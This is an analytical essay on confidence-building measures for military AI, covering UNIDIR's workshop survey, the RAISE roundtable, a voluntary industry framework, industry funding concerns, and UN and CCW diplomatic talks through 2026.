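The 2024 report divides CBMs into actions to take and actions to avoid. Actions to take include transparency measures, such as publishing a national policy or giving notice of a space launch, and cooperation measures, such as naming a contact point or training other countries' officials. Actions to avoid are constraint measures, which Puscas illustrates with two European agreements. The Stockholm Document limited the number of troops in military activities and tied the limits to advance notice. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document limits how often states may hold very large exercises, such as those involving more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. Constraints have been rarer in multilateral talks than in bilateral or regional ones.

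The confidence-building measures (CBMs) that most resemble ordinary arms control are the ones that large groups of states have used least. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that CBMs will achieve what a treaty would.

Biological weapons provide the most discouraging precedent. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit yearly forms about their laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but few do so consistently. Some lack trained staff, but the larger and more persistent problem is that states do not want to take part. Those that do reply may report no major change although their biotechnology industry has advanced, or make mistakes because their agencies failed to coordinate. A form that contradicts public information can create the doubts it was meant to remove. Scientific advances have also threatened to make the wording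 of the forms outdated, a problem that would be worse for AI.

Space offers a more hopeful precedent, at least for reaching agreement. In 2013 a UN expert group produced a consensus report on CBMs in space, although states had not agreed on a definition of a space weapon. Participants in UNIDIR's 2024 workshop cited this when others worried that AI has no clear definition either. UNIDIR had argued in 2017 that states should discuss definitions before drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The space example suggests that CBMs can start sooner, because a rule on giving notice of launches, for instance, only requires states to agree on what a launch is.

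Carrying out the space measures has gone less well. States spent a long time on implementation plans and the process stalled, partly because they wanted to protect what they regarded as national security matters. Companies with satellites to protect began to define their own best practices, which Puscas calls "unofficial CBMs".

The 2013 group also provided a useful test for any measure, which is whether states can say who will carry it out, exactly what they will do and when, and how somebody else will confirm it. A promise to publish a national AI strategy passes easily because anyone can look for the document, but others cannot confirm a promise to test military software thoroughly unless the state reveals something about the tests.

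In cybersecurity, where outsiders can see little of what a state does, the UN process relies mainly on self-reporting. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had no common terminology, so they agreed to exchange lists of their national terms, with explanations. Diplomats working on AI could copy this modest step almost unchanged. Technical specialists were less impressed by the diplomacy and often saw confidence-building measures as new labels for standards they already followed.

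### Ten suggestions and a survey

At the end of May 2024 UNIDIR invited delegates from all the UN's regional groups to a closed workshop. Puscas had drawn up ten possible CBMs, some with two options, as prompts for discussion and not as UNIDIR's recommendations.

Several measures were about sharing knowledge. States could write national AI strategies and advise each other on writing them, or publish what they had learned about testing AI. Technical experts could work on common safety terms and standards through working-level exchanges or in a new international forum. Governments could fund civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity, or support "Track II" exchanges, in which scientists and academics meet unofficially. They could also publish their general methods for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, or pay to train reviewers. To counter proliferation and misuse, they could tighten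 domestic controls or raise awareness in other disarmament bodies.

The remaining suggestions dealt more directly with military conduct. Armed forces could discuss doctrine and rules of engagement, either by working through scenarios that might escalate or by focusing on uses of AI other than weapons. States could agree on principles for particular high-risk uses, including a political commitment to refrain from some of them. They could write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, with red lines for deployment. They could also set up a new GGE, possibly under the UN General Assembly, to work on CBMs for AI.

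Participants scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on "acceptability", meaning its political feasibility, and "impact", meaning how much good they expected from it. The table gives five of the 16 options, with the gap between the two average scores.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact | Impact minus acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
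| Hold military-to-military talks on escalation scenarios | 3.4 | 3.5 | +0.1 |
| Agree on principles for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Create a GGE on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 | +0.2 |

The most acceptable option was a national strategy, which each government writes for itself. An agreement on high-risk uses had the highest expected impact, but it might politically oblige a government to give something up. Puscas suggests that the prospect of commitment explains why such agreements were less acceptable. The results for military talks support this reading, since the talks scored well on both acceptability and expected impact, and they deal with equally dangerous situations but involve only discussion.

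The other options mostly fit this pattern. Funding civilian safety research scored 3.3 for acceptability and 2.8 for impact, the largest gap by which impact fell short of acceptability. Publishing how a state conducts legal reviews scored 3.0 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Paying to train reviewers was more acceptable, at 3.3, perhaps because a state can help others without revealing its own procedures.

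The score for national strategies is less encouraging than it looks, because the measure that governments found easiest is also among the least like the hotline. Puscas counts these strategies as early CBMs because they can signal that a state intends to use AI responsibly, but notes that they do not in themselves build trust between adversaries or settle how to handle an incident. Workshop participants pointed out that CBMs have traditionally been agreements between adversaries.

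Participants scored a new expert group lowest for both usefulness and feasibility. Puscas attributes this partly to fear of duplicating other talks and to the burden on small delegations. One participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Some respondents still rated new institutions highly, which the averages don't show.

All these numbers need to be treated with caution. UNIDIR selected the states, and Puscas does not claim that they represent the whole UN membership. The report gives the averages without the number of respondents. If one person in a group of ten changed a score by one point, the average would shift by 0.1, so the smaller gaps may mean nothing. The "impact" scores were also diplomats' forecasts, with no measure in operation to test them against. The contrast between national strategies and high-risk agreements is worth taking seriously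 mainly because it matches how governments have behaved elsewhere.

Track II exchanges scored 3.5 for acceptability in the survey. But in 2011, members of the Biological Weapons Convention deleted a similar measure, which promoted contacts between scientists, from the convention's confidence-building forms.

### Would CBMs replace a treaty?

By 2023, confidence-building measures were on the timetable of the CCW's expert group, and countries that disagreed about almost everything else supported them. Puscas uses their statements to set out their different reasons.

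Pakistan proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons in March 2023 and held that CBMs draw their meaning from binding rules and complement those rules rather than replace them. In 2022, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, and ten delegations that offered a roadmap to a new CCW protocol, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, had also insisted that CBMs must not become a substitute for a treaty.

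The United Kingdom told the group in 2023 that a treaty could not adequately replace risk reduction and CBMs. In its view, CBMs would not prevent a later treaty, and states would still need them to implement one. Türkiye wanted a step-by-step approach that gave priority to CBMs as a basis for further progress. A Russian paper of 2022 described the role of CBMs in regional and global security but did not present them as a complement to a treaty.

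As worded, the British and Pakistani positions are compatible, since both allow for a treaty with CBMs beside it. The two countries disagree over which should come first, and what happens if the second never arrives. Britain is right that a ban does not give governments a way to communicate in a crisis, but supporters of a treaty had not claimed that it would make CBMs unnecessary. They worried that governments would adopt the voluntary measures, declare the problem under control and stop negotiating.

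Pakistan's stronger claim, that CBMs get their meaning from binding rules, does not fit the history well. The Helsinki measures were voluntary, and European states made them more demanding over the next 15 years. Many states still neglect the biological weapons forms, even though a treaty backs them. These cases support Puscas's conclusion that CBMs can exist either without a treaty or alongside one.

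That conclusion leaves open whether CBMs make a treaty more likely. The UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda describes them as a possible "baseline for the pursuit of legally binding measures", and workshop participants thought that some CBMs for AI might eventually become law. The European record partly supports this view, because the commitments grew stricter, but they remained CBMs. That record also doesn't resolve the fear about lost momentum, because whether momentum was lost depends on what governments would have negotiated without CBMs.

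The dispute also makes the survey harder to interpret. Puscas suggests that some states that want a treaty may have been wary of a code of conduct for autonomous weapons because promoting it could undermine their position in the CCW. If so, low acceptability scores may partly reflect reluctance among governments that want stronger commitments than a code can provide, as well as among those that want to avoid constraints.

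### What UNIDIR took up next

In October 2024, five months after the workshop, UNIDIR followed up on the suggestion that had proved most acceptable by publishing its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*. Many governments had AI policies by then, but, as UNIDIR observed, only a handful of national strategies had a section on security and defence. The Secretary-General had urged states in 2023 to write strategies on responsible AI.

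UNIDIR published the finished version, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, on 19 October 2026. It covers technical, legal and political considerations, and takes up both options under the first of the ten suggestions by encouraging states to write strategies and giving them shared advice on how to do so. A common outline could make the resulting strategies easier to compare and so more useful as a transparency measure, although governments would still be reporting on themselves.

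A month earlier, UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) had returned to cybersecurity for lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building that could inform future talks on military AI. Many of the examples in the 2024 report, including contact points and exchanges of terminology, had come from the same field. In that report, Puscas had cautioned that existing CBMs might be of limited use as templates because AI is used in so many military and civilian activities.

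Interest in CBMs now extends beyond this project. The Secretary-General has asked an advisory board that also serves as UNIDIR's board of trustees to reflect on CBMs across international security and disarmament in 2026–2027, according to the board's report (UNIDIR, 2026). *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, calls for CBMs on emerging military technology, particularly between the United States and China.

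The comparison with 1963 is closest for those two countries. In early 2026 UNIDIR staff met researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing to exchange good practices on CBMs for military AI, and UNIDIR (2026) singled out the university's unofficial US–China exchanges. Participants in such exchanges can test ideas that officials would hesitate to raise, but they cannot commit their governments. The armed forces themselves would have to hold the talks on escalation that scored so well in 2024.

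## The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics and what followed, from 2024

UNIDIR had designed its work on confidence-building measures for governments, but companies were developing much of the software. In March 2024, UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in Bellagio, Italy, to bring governments and companies together. According to UNIDIR, most of the first participants came from industry and research, and a few represented governments.

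RAISE's members cannot commit anyone to anything, so it is not a negotiation. UNIDIR's *RAISE* web page lists 26 people, including officials from the Dutch foreign ministry and the Kenyan and Singaporean defence ministries, scholars from Tsinghua University and the Diplomatic Academy of Russia, an adviser at the ICRC, and staff of Microsoft and Hitachi America. Taking part implies no position on security questions. That probably makes it easier for researchers from Islamabad and Mumbai to sit on the same panel, but it also means that no government has to act on what they agree.

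Nobody on the public membership list works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Palantir, which makes the US military's Maven targeting software. Some members have chosen not to appear on the list, so those companies may still be represented.

### Six priorities

In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) explain the six priority areas that participants chose at Bellagio. They wrote the brief for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul in September 2024. REAIM, which began in 2023, is a series of international meetings outside the UN.

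The first priority is a shared knowledge base. UNIDIR's 2017 primer had put definitions first, but Afina and Persi Paoli report an understanding that universal definitions are unattainable and that endless disagreement over them can hold up progress. They propose a "living" lexicon, which would record how each state uses words such as "autonomy" and "control" and change as usage changes. UNIDIR would also keep a catalogue of risks and identify where governments already agree. The lexicon is a sensible retreat from universal definitions because it would show where states disagree without requiring any of them to give way, although a treaty would still need one agreed meaning for each of its central terms.

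The second priority is trust. States need some trust in each other, users need to trust that a system will work in the setting where they use it, and everyone needs to trust the people involved, from commanders to contractors. The recommendations range from setting "red lines" for unacceptable uses to translating legal duties into technical requirements for engineers. Afina and Persi Paoli also call for ways to monitor, enforce and verify compliance. Their example is an international agreement on technical benchmarks that each state would apply at home. Governments would therefore judge their own systems, as they do in legal reviews.

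On the human element, the third priority, they found no consensus about "meaningful human control" or any of the later phrases, such as "human in the loop". They therefore considered human involvement beyond the moment of attack. Designers can build an interface that lets an operator intervene, and armies can train operators to notice when a system is in a situation it can't handle. Some states can't afford this, so Afina and Persi Paoli want governments to include the cost in the price of a system from the start.

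Data, the fourth priority, matters because a system may learn assumptions from one society and apply them in another. Carrying a gun means different things in different cultures, so using software that treats every armed person as a fighter may break the law in some places. A company that sells a ready-made product may never have seen data from the country where the buyer uses it. Afina and Persi Paoli recommend verifiable standards for data, regular assessments of the effects on human rights, and repeated legal reviews.

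They justify the repeated reviews by describing AI systems as "ever-learning", particularly those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by pursuing rewards. Their example, the Go program AlphaGo, is a poor one because it learned in training and did not change its strategy during a match. Software updates and new surroundings are better reasons to repeat a review, and both apply to almost any military software.

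The fifth priority is managing a system through its whole life, since people can prevent harm at each stage. Buyers must fit new software into old equipment without opening it to attack. The most original point is that an army might retire an ageing system by passing it to someone else, and the system could then behave unpredictably because of how the first owner used it. Afina and Persi Paoli want shared procedures for identifying and replacing such systems, possibly with export controls.

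The last priority is destabilization. AI may worsen existing threats, including arms races, the spread of weapons and hybrid warfare, which mixes military force with other means of pressure. Participants shared no understanding of what causes such instability or how to respond to it, so Afina and Persi Paoli look beyond the armed forces and begin with the meaning of "stability".

The first five areas contain more than two dozen recommendations. Few would pass the test that the UN's space experts set in 2013, because they rarely specify who will do what and when. The recommendation for a lexicon comes closest, because UNIDIR agreed to produce it, but in June 2026 Persi Paoli still listed an AI security lexicon as something UNIDIR would produce.

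### Two conferences in Geneva

RAISE's main public product has been a series of conferences. UNIDIR based the programme of the first, held on 27–28 March 2025, on RAISE's work. The General Assembly had asked governments and others for their views on military AI, with a deadline a few weeks after the conference (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR describes the conference as a channel for substantive input into official talks.

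The second conference took place on 18–19 June 2026, at the Palais des Nations and online. Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* lists diplomats, military representatives, researchers and companies among the intended participants. The agenda had widened to include cyber threats and deepfakes in conflict. UNIDIR scheduled the conference directly after the UN's talks on military AI so that delegates could attend both.

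Discussions of this kind spread expertise well but are less effective at assigning duties. At a workshop on AI in security, Alexi Drew of the ICRC argued for building legal and ethical checks into every stage of a system's life. The panel agreed that governments, industry, civil society and individuals all share responsibility, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*. That is true, but it leaves companies' specific duties undefined.

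### A voluntary code for companies

UNIDIR has tried to be more specific about companies' role. In February 2026, at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, it joined the UN human rights office in launching the drafting process for its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. In October UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, described the framework as still in development.

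The framework will contain principles and practical guidelines. UNIDIR intends to ground it in international law and to draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It covers a system's design, data and testing, as well as maintenance and support after deployment. The public description lists these stages but doesn't set duties for them, such as a minimum test before sale or a deadline for reporting a fault.

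The guidelines are voluntary and impose no penalty on companies that ignore them. A company can also help write them without endorsing the result. Their best chance of having an effect is through customers. UNIDIR hopes the framework will show governments what responsible procurement looks like, and a defence ministry could copy parts of it into its contracts. Those parts would then bind the supplier, but only because that government had chosen to include them and was willing to enforce them.

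### Who pays, and who writes

The obvious objection is that companies are helping to fund and shape talks about their own products. Persi Paoli and colleagues foresaw in 2020 that states might see this as a conflict of interest. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) calls the danger a form of regulatory capture, in which engagement becomes undue influence over policies and standards. States insist that they alone should make the decisions. SIPRI replies that a decision is not independent just because states formally control it, and that governments need enough knowledge of their own to set the terms on which companies take part.

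The roles can overlap, as they do for Microsoft. It helps fund UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, which wrote the 2024 brief, and it supported both RAISE and the brief. Two of its employees are on the RAISE membership list. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation are the three named contributors to the industry framework, and all three have people in RAISE.

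UNIDIR argues that the private sector now has the relevant knowledge. Afina and Persi Paoli point out that much of the research and investment takes place there, and UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) adds that companies make the important design choices long before anyone deploys a system. This is a strong argument for consulting companies, but a weaker one for taking their money or letting them help draft the guidelines, since a government can question an engineer without doing either.

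The 2024 brief gives mixed evidence of sponsor influence. Companies would probably welcome its calls for incentives, for mutual recognition of regulations to lower costs, and for highlighting "success stories" of AI in conflict, but they would have less reason to like enforcement mechanisms or human rights assessments. Eight governments also fund the programme, so Microsoft cannot dictate its work. Nothing in the brief shows that a sponsor changed a recommendation.

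It would be hard to tell if one had. Before the launch in A Coruña, UNIDIR and the human rights office met companies privately under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not who said it. The rule makes people more candid about gaps in their testing, but it also prevents outsiders from learning which company argued against which guideline. Some contributors to the framework have also chosen to remain unnamed. UNIDIR could reduce the suspicion considerably by publishing successive drafts with the comments it received.

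### When the customer refuses the limit

A dispute in the United States tested voluntary limits, though UNIDIR does not make this comparison. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

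A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

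UNIDIR's framework is mainly about companies that might do too little. In this case a company wanted a limit and its customer did not, and a voluntary code cannot settle that disagreement. A common baseline might help a little, because a government would find it harder to single out one supplier if every supplier asked for the same terms. But this would work only if competitors kept to those terms when a contract was at stake.

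There is also a case against letting suppliers decide, because a company that sets conditions on military operations takes on part of a decision that states regard as theirs. Anyone who objects on these grounds should accept that states have to set the limits, through national law or a treaty. One American case shows that a company's restraint may depend on the buyer's consent, though it cannot show how other governments would behave.

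### A centre with rival funders

On 17 June 2026 UNIDIR announced its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, a permanent platform for its research, dialogue and training. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss writes that many groups are working on AI governance in parallel without connecting effectively. The aim is better coordination, "not a single, unified framework". This fits the institute's 2020 forecast that states would not negotiate one treaty on all military AI, though Persi Paoli and colleagues had presented the lack of a single framework as a limit, while Geiss presents it as a goal.

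The centre's first research topics include agentic AI, software that can plan and carry out a task over many steps. The idea of decision support depends on a distinction between advice and action, which agentic AI blurs. A program that gathers intelligence, ranks targets and passes an instruction to a drone does more than advise, even if a person approved the task at the start.

The Associated Press reported in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026) that, according to Geiss, all five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) had given the centre money. Their shared support makes it harder for any of them to dismiss the centre as a rival's project, but it does not show that they want the same rules. In December 2025, all of them except China voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear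 command systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to United Nations records. The resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may explain some of the opposition.

In October 2026 Geiss announced three further projects: a forum on military AI to be launched on the 22nd, consultations on the industry framework, and work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. The Associated Press found Geiss "vague" about what the forum would do. On its website, the centre now invites governments, companies, academics and civil society to join the forum, which suggests that the forum is running. UNIDIR manages the centre, with expert input from an advisory council. In November UNIDIR (2026) advertised an event on the centre's progress in its first six months.

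### Where the formal talks stand

The newer of two formal diplomatic tracks began in late 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, covering more than weapons. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, companies and others, and a report followed in 2025.

A second resolution, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, set up informal exchanges in Geneva where governments could discuss that report and possible next steps. The United States and Russia, both major military powers, had voted against both that text and the nuclear one in committee, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

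The exchanges, held on 15–17 June 2026, were the first meeting under UN auspices on military AI as a whole. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Delegates heard how American forces had used Maven to help find targets in Iran earlier that year. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and may cause unintended escalation. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

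On 30 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution mandating structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. SIPRI notes that states have yet to agree on what outcome they want, and the dialogues are supposed to take up that question. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) sees a chance to merge the scattered initiatives into a single forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult.

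Autonomous weapons remain on the older track, in the CCW. Its expert group had to prepare elements of an instrument for the treaty's 2026 Review Conference. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a result, while in the General Assembly it can only vote no. Supporters of new rules have used the Assembly to show their numbers, although its resolutions do not oblige any state to give up a weapon. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the figure for 2026.

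Some of UNIDIR's contribution is easy to document. It sent the Secretary-General a formal submission in response to the 2024 resolution. It advised the hosts of the REAIM summits (the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain), ran regional consultations for the summits in 2025 and published a summary of what states had said. It also held two conferences for delegates, timed to help them prepare for or follow up on official talks.

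Its effect on government decisions is much harder to establish. The 2024 resolution covered military uses of AI beyond weapons, as UNIDIR had urged in 2020 when it drew attention to decision support systems. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications* describes the institute's contribution as significant, but also credits the REAIM summits and an American political declaration of 2023 with preparing the ground. UNIDIR had advised the summits' hosts, so it may deserve some of that credit too. The United States is a clearer case, and less flattering to UNIDIR. It stayed away from the UN's first talks on military AI in the same week that UNIDIR opened a centre which, according to Geiss, Washington helps to fund.
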